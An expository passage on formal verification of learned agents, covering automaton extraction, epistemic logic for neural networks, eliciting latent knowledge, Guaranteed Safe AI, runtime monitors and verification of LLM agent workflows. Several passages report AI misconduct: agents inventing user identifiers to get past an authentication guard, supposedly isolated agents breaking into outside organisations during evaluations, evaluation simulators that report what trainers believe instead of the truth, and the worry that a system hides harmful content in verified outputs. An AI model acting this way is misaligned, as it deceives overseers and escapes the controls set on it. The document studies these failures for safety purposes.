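Training rarely gives such exact values. Suppose an idle step multiplies h by 0.99 instead. The procedure then finds a new hidden state after every idle step: 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on. A common remedy is to merge hidden states that lie close together. If the researchers use only logs with short idle stretches, they see one cluster near 1 and one at 0, and get the same two-state automaton as before. But 0.99⁶⁹ is just below ½, so after 69 idle steps the robot enters the aisle despite the revocation. Merging only states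 that behave identically gives a larger automaton that shows this fault. It has 70 states, one for each number of idle steps from 0 to 68 since the revocation and one for "may enter".

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes two main families of extraction methods. One clusters hidden states and can produce ordinary, weighted or probabilistic automata. The other extends Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton from queries about whether the network accepts a particular string and whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. Running the network answers the first kind of query. Answering the second is itself a verification problem, so tools often just search for a string on which the two disagree. The paper's own method handles inputs that are vectors of numbers, for which an automaton with a separate transition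 for each input would need infinitely many transitions.

Scale limits these methods too. Marzari and Marchesini note that when extraction divides the hidden space into cells, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of memory entries. With ten intervals per entry, a memory of 12 entries has 10¹² cells. A formula that holds for the extracted automaton may also fail for the agent, unless someone proves that the automaton and the network agree.

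### Recovering a world model from a policy

Automaton extraction recovers how an agent's memory changes. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an algorithm given only the agent's policy can estimate the probability of every transition in the environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent observes the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an extra input. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal must be reached now, at the next step or eventually, as the goal specifies. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best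 possible chance.

The proof finds the probability p that an action succeeds by giving the agent an either-or goal: go left first and then succeed at most k times in n attempts, or go right first and then succeed more than k times. A good agent picks the likelier option, and we can identify that option from its first move. As k increases, the agent switches from right to left near k = pn, so we can estimate p from the value of k at which it switches. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the options are about equally likely, but they are that close only when k is within roughly √n of pn.

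The worst-case error in the estimated probabilities falls in proportion to 1/√n, so making the goals four times as long halves it. The error also falls as δ gets smaller, and for any δ below 1 it can be made as small as we like by making n large enough. Nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals it must achieve with its next action. Richens and colleagues show this by constructing a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

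A simplified version of the algorithm was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal length at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

A verifier could use the recovered probabilities as its transition relation, and Richens and colleagues suggest this as a benefit for safety. But the assumptions exclude many safety problems. They rule out states the agent can never leave, such as the delivery robot's collision state. *General agents contain world models* (2025), another version of the paper, calls environments without such traps "communicating". An agent that is slightly imperfect, or only handles goals of limited length, also need not have learned about rare events. If driving causes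 a collision once in 10,000 attempts, success at a goal with 50 attempts hardly depends on that risk. The goals also refer to states of the environment, so someone must already have listed and labelled those states.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to policies that choose actions at random and to environments that the agent only partly observes. But if every state produces the same observation, the best policy is the same for all transition probabilities, so they can't be recovered from it. The theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows its environment in any deeper sense.

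## What it means for a learned agent to know or believe something

Designers may want a robot to drive only if it knows that the aisle is clear. Under the standard definition in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every state it can't tell apart from the actual one. The foggy camera makes C and P look the same, so the delivery robot never knows that the aisle is clear and must either risk a collision or make no deliveries.

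Now suppose the camera fogs up only sometimes, so its reading can be "empty", "person" or "blurred". A robot that drives only on "empty" avoids collisions and still makes some deliveries. Designers can write the rule as

G (driving → K clear),

where "driving" labels the states in which the robot chooses to drive. K clear is true on the reading "empty" only if the model contains no state that combines this reading with a person in the aisle. If the designers forget such a state, the proof goes through and the real robot may still hit someone. Leaving states out of a model can only add to the basic facts that its agents "know".

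### Internal states and S5

Lomuscio and Penczek use models called interpreted systems, in which epistemic arrows join the states where an agent's internal state is the same. These arrows lead from every state to itself, run both ways and are transitive, so knowledge obeys the axioms of a logic called S5.

| Axiom | Meaning | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | the agent knows what follows from its knowledge | none |
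| T: Kφ → φ | whatever the agent knows is true | every state has an arrow to itself |
| 4: Kφ → KKφ | positive introspection: the agent knows what it knows | arrows are transitive |
| 5: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | negative introspection: the agent knows what it doesn't know | any two states that one state points to also point to each other |

S5 also includes ordinary propositional logic and a rule that the agent knows every valid formula. To see why axiom 4 holds, suppose Kφ is true at s. If t has the same internal state as s, and u has the same one as t, then u has the same internal state as s, so φ is true at u. Kφ is therefore true at every such t, which means KKφ is true at s.

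Many philosophers think S5 is too strong a logic for human knowledge. The textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* gives the example of someone with misleading evidence who believes they know a claim that is false. They don't know the claim, but they don't know that they don't know it, so negative introspection fails. Dirt on the robot's lens can also give the robot misleading evidence. If the dirt can hide a person and produce the reading "empty", an interpreted system implies that the robot never knows the aisle is clear, even when the lens is clean.

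The textbook describes another account that avoids this result, in which an agent knows a fact if conditions are normal and its internal state guarantees the fact under normal conditions. The robot then knows that the aisle is clear when the lens is clean and the reading is "empty". Positive introspection still holds. When the lens is dirty, the robot doesn't know that the aisle is clear and doesn't know that it lacks this knowledge, so negative introspection fails.

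Belief allows for mistakes more directly. Its arrows lead only to plausible states, such as those with a clean lens, so when the reading is "empty", the robot believes the aisle is clear even if it isn't. The usual logic of belief, KD45, drops axiom T and instead requires beliefs to be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* shows that defining knowledge as true belief isn't equivalent to the S5 definition. If the lens is clean and the reading is "empty", the robot correctly believes the aisle is clear, but it doesn't know this in the S5 sense because it can't rule out a dirty lens and a hidden person. An agent's weights don't determine which states are plausible, so someone also has to decide that.

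### Which differences in activations count

The obvious choice of internal state for a neural agent is the full list of its activations, the numbers its network computes. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts give a language model different hidden states at the last token, and that training preserves this property. If any difference in activations counts as a different internal state, a language model knows every fact that its prompt determines. Under this definition, for example, it knows whether a long document in its prompt contains an even number of commas, even if it always answers that question wrongly.

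The theorem treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them. A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has about 10¹⁹'⁷²⁸ possible values, far fewer than the 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ contexts of the language model in the previous section, so some contexts must share the same last hidden state. Their activations at earlier positions may still differ.

The definition also gives odd results for facts stored in the weights. If Paris is the capital of France in every state of the formal model, every agent counts as knowing it, even a thermostat. To express that a language model learned this in training, the formal model must include states in which France has a different capital and training produced different weights.

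Designers could instead count two internal states as the same if the policy would act identically from either one, given any further observations. S5 still holds, because this relation is also transitive and symmetric. But a robot that always halts would never know whether a person is in the aisle, even if its network contains a perfect person detector, because the detector's output never changes what the robot does.

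### Thresholds and positive introspection

Another way to ignore unimportant differences is to treat two sets of activations as the same if the distance between them is within some threshold. Suppose a robot's network has two activations, the threshold is 6, and the possible states are a = (0, 0), b = (3, 4) and c = (6, 8). States a and b are 5 apart, as are b and c, but a and c are 10 apart. The aisle is clear in a and b but not in c.

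| Actual state | States within the threshold | clear | K clear | KK clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | true | true | false |
| b | a, b, c | true | false | false |
| c | b, c | false | false | false |

In state a, the robot knows that the aisle is clear but doesn't know that it knows this, so positive introspection fails. In state b, it doesn't know that the aisle is clear, but it can't rule out being in state a, where it does know, so negative introspection fails.

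Changing the threshold wouldn't solve the problem in general. If activations can vary continuously, a chain of small steps links any two of them, so a transitive relation that treats all sufficiently close activations as the same must treat all activations as the same. Sorting activations into clusters restores transitivity, but two almost identical activations on either side of a boundary then count as different.

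The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that human knowledge also needs a margin for error. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, discusses Williamson's example of someone who looks at a crowd without counting it. Williamson assumes that, for every n, this person knows that "if there are exactly n people, I don't know that there aren't exactly n − 1."

Suppose the observer knows that the number isn't 0. By positive introspection, they know that they know this. By Williamson's assumption, if the number were 1, they wouldn't know that it isn't 0, so they can conclude that the number isn't 1. The same reasoning rules out 2, then 3, and eventually the true number, which is impossible. Williamson concludes that positive introspection is false.

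Halpern rejects the assumption instead, using the example of a robot that measures the sugar in a cup of coffee. With n grains in the cup, its sensor reading is a whole number between (n − 4)/10 and (n + 4)/10, both rounded down. Sixteen grains can give a reading of 2, but 15 always give 1. So if there are 16 grains and the reading is 2, a robot with a correct model of its sensor knows that there aren't 15. The robot may report two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most 1, which makes its reports intransitive. S5 still applies to what the robot knows, because having the same reading is transitive.

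Halpern's analysis suits digital networks because they have an exact internal state at every step. Thresholds instead measure what, in Halpern's description, an agent will definitely report. Suppose a distance sensor is accurate to within 2 cm, and a robot reports "safe" only if it knows that the nearest person is at least 180 cm away. The robot needs a reading of at least 182 cm, which it is certain to get only if the true distance is at least 184 cm, a combined margin of 4 cm. At 185 cm it will definitely report "safe", but at 182 cm it might not. This is the same failure of introspection as in the table.

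Knowledge with a threshold is therefore closer to robustness than to S5 knowledge. Robustness may well be the better safety requirement, but designers can't use S5 to reason about it. A single fixed threshold is also crude, because the same distance between activations can matter in one situation and not in another. *Uncertainty About Evidence* (2019) shows how a model can allow for this. In its example, someone glancing at a clock sees only roughly where the minute hand points, and the size of the error can vary independently of the hand's position.

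### Logical omniscience

Under the standard definition, an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Suppose a language model's context contains the product of two 300-digit prime numbers. The factors are the same in every state with that context, so the model "knows" them, although no known method could find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. *Logic 2: Modal Logic* suggests reading K as implicit knowledge, meaning the information an agent has, whether or not it can work out the consequences.

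On this reading, a proof that an agent doesn't know something is more useful than a proof that it does. If K password is false, the agent can't deduce the password from its information, however much computation it uses, though it could still guess it. A proof of K clear shows only that the agent has the information, and its policy may still fail to use it.

Logicians have proposed several repairs:

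- Awareness logics give each state a list of formulas that the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows φ if Kφ is true and φ is on the list.
- Impossible-worlds models add states where the laws of logic or arithmetic fail. If the agent can't rule out a state in which the product has different factors, it doesn't know the real ones.
- Hyperintensional logics allow an agent to have different attitudes towards logically equivalent statements.

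*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) develops a hyperintensional logic and illustrates it with William III of England, who had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it can't", but William could know only the first. In the paper's models, every statement has a topic, built from the topics of its parts. An agent is ignorant of whether a statement is true if it doesn't grasp the statement's topic, or if the statement is true in some of the states the agent can't rule out and false in others.

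This repair doesn't help with the prime factors, because a language model that grasps numbers and multiplication has no missing topic and so still counts as knowing the factors. Awareness lists and impossible worlds can give the right answer, but only if someone decides which formulas or worlds to include. For a neural agent, that decision requires finding out what the agent can work out, which is what the logic was supposed to describe.

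### How language models handle epistemic puzzles

Researchers can also test whether language models reason correctly about knowledge. In the muddy children puzzle, Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Carol doesn't. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether their own forehead is muddy.

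*Grounded Continuation* (2026), which presents a program for checking conversations with language models, traces the possible states.

| Event | Possible states left |
|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 8 |
| The father says that at least one child is muddy | 7 |
| Nobody knows in the first round | 4 |
| Alice and Bob know in the second round, but Carol doesn't | 1 |

Every child can already see at least one muddy face, so the father's statement tells them nothing new about the mud. But it makes it common knowledge that at least one child is muddy, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before the statement, Alice couldn't rule out that she was clean, in which case Bob would have seen no muddy faces.

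*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,400 puzzles of this type, each with ten agents. Some puzzles used classic stories such as the muddy children, and others used new ones, such as gymnasts who each learn every result except their own. In the symmetric puzzles, every agent observes all the others, and a simple formula gives the answer. In the asymmetric puzzles, each agent observes a random selection of the others, so a solver has to track which states remain possible.

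Most of the models solved the symmetric puzzles, even with the new stories, but all of them were much less accurate on the asymmetric ones. GPT-5 did better with the new stories than with the classic ones, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did better with the classics. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recognize a familiar type of problem rather than work through the possibilities. However, the asymmetric puzzles are also harder, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from relying on recognition and how much from the added difficulty. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

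Each prompt contained enough information to determine the answer. So if we count all of a model's activations as part of its state, every model "knew" the answer to every puzzle under the standard definition of knowledge, including the puzzles it got wrong.

### Getting an agent to report what it believes

An agent may also have information that it doesn't report. Suppose a robot has a camera and a laser scanner, and its trainers teach it to answer the question "Is anyone in the aisle?" They label each answer right or wrong by looking at the camera image. When the image is clear, their labels are always correct. When the image is foggy, the scanner may detect a person the trainers can't see. We want the robot to say "yes", but it may have learned to give the answer the trainers would label right, which is "no".

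Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues state it mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They represent the environment as a causal diagram, a graph of which variables influence which, and the agent's beliefs as a second diagram with the same variables. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value that the agent's own diagram makes most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

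An agent is "robustly capable" if it gets the best possible score under every change in the environment's probabilities. An "evaluation simulator" always gives the answer that the evaluator believes. The paper proves two main results about these agents:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the labelers regularly overlook people in grey overalls, a robot gets the highest score by overlooking them too.
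2. If the evaluator is always right during training but makes mistakes in some other situation, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This assumes that the training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

The second result follows because the honest agent and the simulator give the same answers throughout training and get the same score, so an indifferent method has no basis for selecting the honest agent over the simulator.

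Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. An agent with very different concepts might have no variable for "person", and it is then unclear what an honest answer to a question about people would be.

The assumption of indifference is the most important limit on the second result. Real training methods favor some networks over others, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they would produce a simulator. They may even favor honest agents, but developers can't tell this from the training scores. Friedl and colleagues leave open whether developers could use interpretability methods, which examine a network's activations, to give feedback on honesty. Such methods would have to identify beliefs in the activations, so developers would again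 need to decide which differences count.

### Networks with possible worlds built in

Some networks have an explicit Kripke structure as part of their design. In Sulc (2025), in *Modal Logical Neural Networks*, the designer chooses a finite set of worlds, and the network stores lower and upper limits on how true each basic fact is in each world. A matrix A contains a number from 0 to 1 for every pair of worlds, which says how accessible the second is from the first. The designer can fix this matrix or let the network learn it. Leaving out the separate limits, the value of □φ at world w is approximately the smallest value, over all worlds w′, of

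1 − A(w, w′) + φ(w′).

Suppose the aisle is clear but the camera is blurred. The actual world has accessibility 1, and a world with a person in the aisle has accessibility 0.6. The value of "clear" is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. The two terms are 1 and 0.4, so the value of K clear is 0.4.

The S5 axioms don't automatically hold in these networks. Training can encourage axiom T, for example, by adding a penalty of (1 − A(w, w))² for each world. In one of Sulc's experiments, larger penalties reduced violations of the axioms but made the learned matrix fit the data worse. The error for axiom T never fell below about 0.46, so K in such a network can apply to false statements.

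A learned matrix also creates a problem for safety rules. If a rule requires K clear to be 1 before the robot drives, training can satisfy it by lowering the accessibility of the world with a person from 0.6 to 0. The robot then "knows" that the aisle is clear, although its camera is no better. Sulc describes cutting links between worlds as one way training can resolve contradictions. This makes sense when the goal is to learn the links from data, but a designer who wants to prove something about the robot's knowledge should base the links on facts about its sensors.

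*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) applies these networks to robots, drones and code review, and usually checks the axioms after training instead of enforcing them. Sulc calls the case studies "illustrations, not benchmarks" and reports that simpler methods did as well or better on most of the tasks. Sulc claims one advantage for the networks, which is that people can inspect the learned matrix entry by entry.

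An ordinary network has no such matrix. We can still construct a Kripke structure for it from the outside, but we can do this for any system with internal states. The construction therefore doesn't show that the network represents possible situations or keeps track of which ones it can't rule out. Evidence that it does would have to come from experiments on the network's activations.

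## Whether a proof about the model covers the deployed agent

A proof that the delivery robot satisfies G ¬collision is a proof about five states and the arrows between them. To conclude that the real robot is safe, engineers need three separate claims:

1. The formula holds in the model.
2. The model fits the system, so it allows everything that the real robot and its surroundings can do.
3. The formula captures safety, so every run that satisfies it is acceptable.

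Each claim can be false while the other two are true. The first is false if the policy drives when a person is in the aisle. The second is false if people can step into a clear aisle after the robot has started. The third is false if the robot never hits anyone but halts in front of a fire exit.

A verifier can settle only the first claim. Suppose engineers are 99.9% confident in the first claim, 90% in the second and 80% in the third. Their doubts add up to 30.1%, so they can be at least 69.9% confident that all three are true. A perfect verifier would raise that minimum to 70%.

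### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to show that the systems are safe, and that testing can't provide enough evidence. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date, for example if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

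The alternative they propose rests on three premises:

1. A world model describes every future effect of the AI system that matters for safety. Where feasible, it errs by allowing more than can really happen.
2. A specification states which effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate.
3. A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

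Together, these components are meant to give a quantitative safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. For the world model, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 is a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound abstraction of physics. Level 5 has no world model because the specification covers every possible world.

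The verifier's result is about the world model, so applying it to the real world requires a further argument. In a simple example, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy proved safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in 100,000.

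Engineers have to estimate ε from data, because the proof doesn't supply it. The earlier bounds on the distance between a learned model and its environment were far too loose for this purpose.

### Objections to the world model

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the framework paper, quotes his example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that bugs in the code would not make its onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the program. Dickson adds that a model of a physical process needs detailed data about its starting conditions.

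Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality.

According to the reply, a world model has to be sound but not exact. A model that only bounds the temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 10 or 40, and it may not need complete data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model would list a set of actions each person might take, and the verifier would have to prove that the specification holds for all of them.

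This is a good answer to Dickson's point about approximation, because a rough model can support a true guarantee if it errs only by allowing too much. It doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, since someone still has to justify "below 50 degrees". A model that allows too much can also leave the always-halting robot as the only one that passes. The reply mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulator is good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified limit on its error.

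A second defence is to watch for errors after deployment. A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a more cautious backup controller if they differ. This works only if the backup can still prevent the harm, so some designs check this at every step.

Suppose a robot needs 3 metres to stop and moves at most 1 metre per step. If two more steps could bring it within 3 metres of a wall, the backup takes over at the next step, when at least 3 metres are left. Nobody has to verify the neural policy, because it can do anything until the backup takes over. The engineers still have to be right about the sensor, the position of the wall and the stopping distance, which a wet floor could increase beyond 3 metres.

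### Objections to the specification

Many safety requirements mention harm, which is hard to define in a formula. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many different facts, so the rule would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Engineers could use a measurable proxy for harm, but a proxy that works in ordinary situations may stop working when a capable system optimizes for it.

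Dickson doesn't expect proofs that drones will never hurt people, that chatbots will never misinform them or that DNA synthesis machines are safe. Hatfield-Dodds is especially critical of the last idea, saying we would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology to verify that a piece of DNA is safe for humans.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The author expects it to suit power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well. For DNA, the reply proposes a narrower test. To show that a virus can't infect humans, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Dalrymple and colleagues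 mention a still narrower goal, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens.

The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different formulas. "Can't make these pathogens" is the easiest to prove, but it doesn't rule out a newly designed virus. "Can't enter human cells" covers new viruses too, but it doesn't rule out one that destroys wheat. Hatfield-Dodds's estimate is about "safe for humans", which is much closer to what people want and much harder to check.

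### Objections to the verifier

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of a language model are intractable to reason about. Even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than the aircraft networks in the earlier experiments. He is less convincing when he says that proofs become completely irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Rounding can invalidate such a proof, but verifiers can account for rounding.

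The framework avoids the problem of size by having the verifier check an AI system's output instead of its weights. For example, if a language model translated a program from C into Rust, the verifier would prove that the two programs do the same thing, regardless of how the model produced the translation.

Critics worry that a very capable system could hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. The proposed reply is to also require a proof that the output is the only correct one. The system could then choose only between giving that output and declining to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most programs have many correct translations, so this condition would rule out a lot of useful work. A weaker version of the proposal would limit how much information the choice of output can carry.

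*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* denies Dickson's view that supporters of the framework are promising failure rates of zero. It gives examples of more modest guarantees, such as a proof that a component has at most a 1% chance of getting hotter than 15°C. The weakest type is an estimate that approaches the right value as the computer runs longer but can be badly wrong at any given moment. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, it falls below the level needed for a strong guarantee.

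Dickson also objects that people can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. The reply recommends tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These would show that the right software is running, but not that the world model describes the right warehouse.

### Threat modelling as an alternative

Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why we think it would or wouldn't. He also doubts that AI developers can avoid the problem by using AI to write verified software in place of general-purpose systems. Ordinary programs won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and anyone can turn an AI tool that recommends actions into an agent by running it in a loop.

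The title of his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, overstates the disagreement. The talk supports formal verification as one approach among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims. The published reply argues that the framework deserves serious investment but does not predict that it will succeed.

Threat modelling and world modelling also overlap. In the example of translating C into Rust, Dalrymple and colleagues' world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a threat model of what an attacker can do. Someone has to write the threat model either way, and a verifier can then check its consequences more thoroughly than a person could. If nobody can write the threats down precisely, there is nothing to verify against, and Hatfield-Dodds's advice seems right.

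### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024. Ammann, the programme's director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that its first aim was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Another hope was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

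The plan has changed a lot since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the director, explained that the programme had cancelled its machine-learning work because general-purpose AI was improving so fast that he expected it to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million set aside for that work into open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

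Cybersecurity is now the first application of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme. According to the programme's page, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and invited proposals on security-critical software until 1 July 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's stated reason for the change is the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Even so, the programme now starts with software, where Dickson's objections are weakest because engineers can describe software far more exactly than a warehouse or a human body. There is also evidence that verified software resists attack in practice. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into the systems containing them, including a manned helicopter. Ammann expects AI to do much of the work of finding proofs, leaving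 people to examine the specifications and assumptions.

### A language model inside a workflow

The second claim is especially hard to establish for language-model agents, because nobody can write a small, accurate model of what the network will do. One solution is to treat the language model as a component that may return anything and verify the state machine around it, as Dantas and colleagues do in a system called AgentVerify.

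Suppose an agent handles refunds for the warehouse's customers. An ordinary program sends each conversation to a language model, reads the action the model proposes and carries it out.

| State | What happens | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| M | the language model proposes an action | L, W or E, or M again if the output is unreadable |
| L | the program looks up an order | M |
| W | the program shows a proposed refund to a member of staff | A or M |
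| A | the member of staff has approved the refund | P |
| P | the program pays the refund | M |
| E | the conversation has ended | E |

With "approved" as the label of A and "paid" as the label of P, the requirement that every payment needs approval is

G (X paid → approved).

The formula is true because every run starts in M and the only arrow into P comes from A. State M has an arrow for every kind of output, so the proof doesn't depend on which language model the company uses. It still holds if the company retrains the model or a hostile customer takes control of the conversation. A real language model may produce only some of these runs, but removing runs never makes a true LTL formula false.

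Checks of this type are fast and can find real mistakes. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof extracts such graphs from software written with four common agent frameworks. Of the 18 workflows tested, 55% violated a policy on human approval and 27% had structural defects. The tool takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. The sample is small, so the percentages may not be typical.

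The method requires engineers to fix the workflow in advance, but most deployed agents plan as they go. For those agents, the workflow graph may shrink to little more than one state in which the language model can call any tool. A proof can then rely only on restrictions built into the tools.

### What a proof cannot show if the model may do anything

The formula F ended, "the conversation eventually ends", is false of the refund agent because the language model might look up orders forever. The engineers can make it true by having the program end every conversation after 20 actions. No such limit can guarantee that a customer who is owed a refund gets one, because the language model may never propose the refund.

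Some safety requirements fail for the same reason. "No refund is larger than the price of the order" is false unless the program compares the two amounts or the staff never approve an excessive refund. Every guarantee about this system comes from the code and people around the language model. If a requirement depends on the model's judgment, designers have to replace that judgment with a check in code before they can prove that the requirement holds.

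Such checks can leave an agent of little use, as in the earlier study where agents found ways around a guard. Some made up user identifiers to get past authentication. Dantas and colleagues describe a design that did better, Agent-C, which stops a language model from generating a tool call that breaks the rules, so it generates a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the design.

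The proof also assumes that the language model can affect the world only through the listed actions. If the company adds a tool that runs arbitrary code, the agent may be able to contact the payment service directly. The real system then has an arrow from M to P that the formal model lacks. Assumptions about isolation have failed in practice. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to an August report by the evaluation organization METR. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

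### Where the probabilities come from

Suppose the company stops requiring approval for small refunds and accepts that the agent will sometimes pay one by mistake. The engineers replace "may do anything" with a probability of 0.001 that the agent pays a wrong refund on any request. The probability of at least one wrong refund in 100 requests is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If each step of the model is one request, the PCTL formula P≤0.1 [F≤100 wrong] is true.

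The model checker calculates the 9.5% exactly, but the 0.001 has to come from elsewhere, usually from counting errors in tests. If testers try about 3,000 typical requests and find no wrong refunds, they can be 95% confident that the rate for such requests is at most 0.001.

The result may not hold if the inputs change. Suppose that after deployment, 1% of requests contain a trick that works half the time. The average rate of wrong refunds rises to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006, and the risk over 100 requests rises to about 45%. The deployed agent no longer satisfies the formula, although its weights and the surrounding program have not changed.

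Engineers can make the claim less fragile by giving ordinary and hostile requests separate probabilities and letting the environment choose between them. The result then holds for any mixture of the two, including the worst case, where every request is hostile and a wrong refund within 100 requests is almost certain. The designers therefore need a reason to think that hostile requests are rare, or they must restore the approval step. The model would still not cover a new kind of trick whose success rate nobody has measured.

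Another option is to keep updating the probabilities. ProbGuard, another system in the survey, builds a Markov chain from records of an agent's behavior and uses it to predict violations. In tests on autonomous driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and checks probability claims against it.

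Updating helps when conditions change slowly or violations are frequent. When violations are rare, the evidence arrives late. At the new rate of 0.006, the refund agent handles about 167 requests on average before it pays its first wrong refund, and someone then has to notice the error.

### Whether the formula says what people meant

Even if the model fits the refund system perfectly, G (X paid → approved) may not be what the company needs. The formula is true if the staff approve every refund without reading the request. It's also true if they approve a refund of £10 and the program pays £100, because the labels don't record the amount.

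A verifier can't detect this kind of mistake, and it reports "no violation" just as it would for a good formula. The risk increases when a language model writes the formula. Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

One way to find such mistakes is to look for cases that satisfy one candidate formula but violate another. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help find these cases. For refunds, a second candidate might require each payment to match the amount and account that the staff approved. The £100 payment satisfies the first formula but violates the second. A manager who sees that example can tell which formula is right without knowing any logic.
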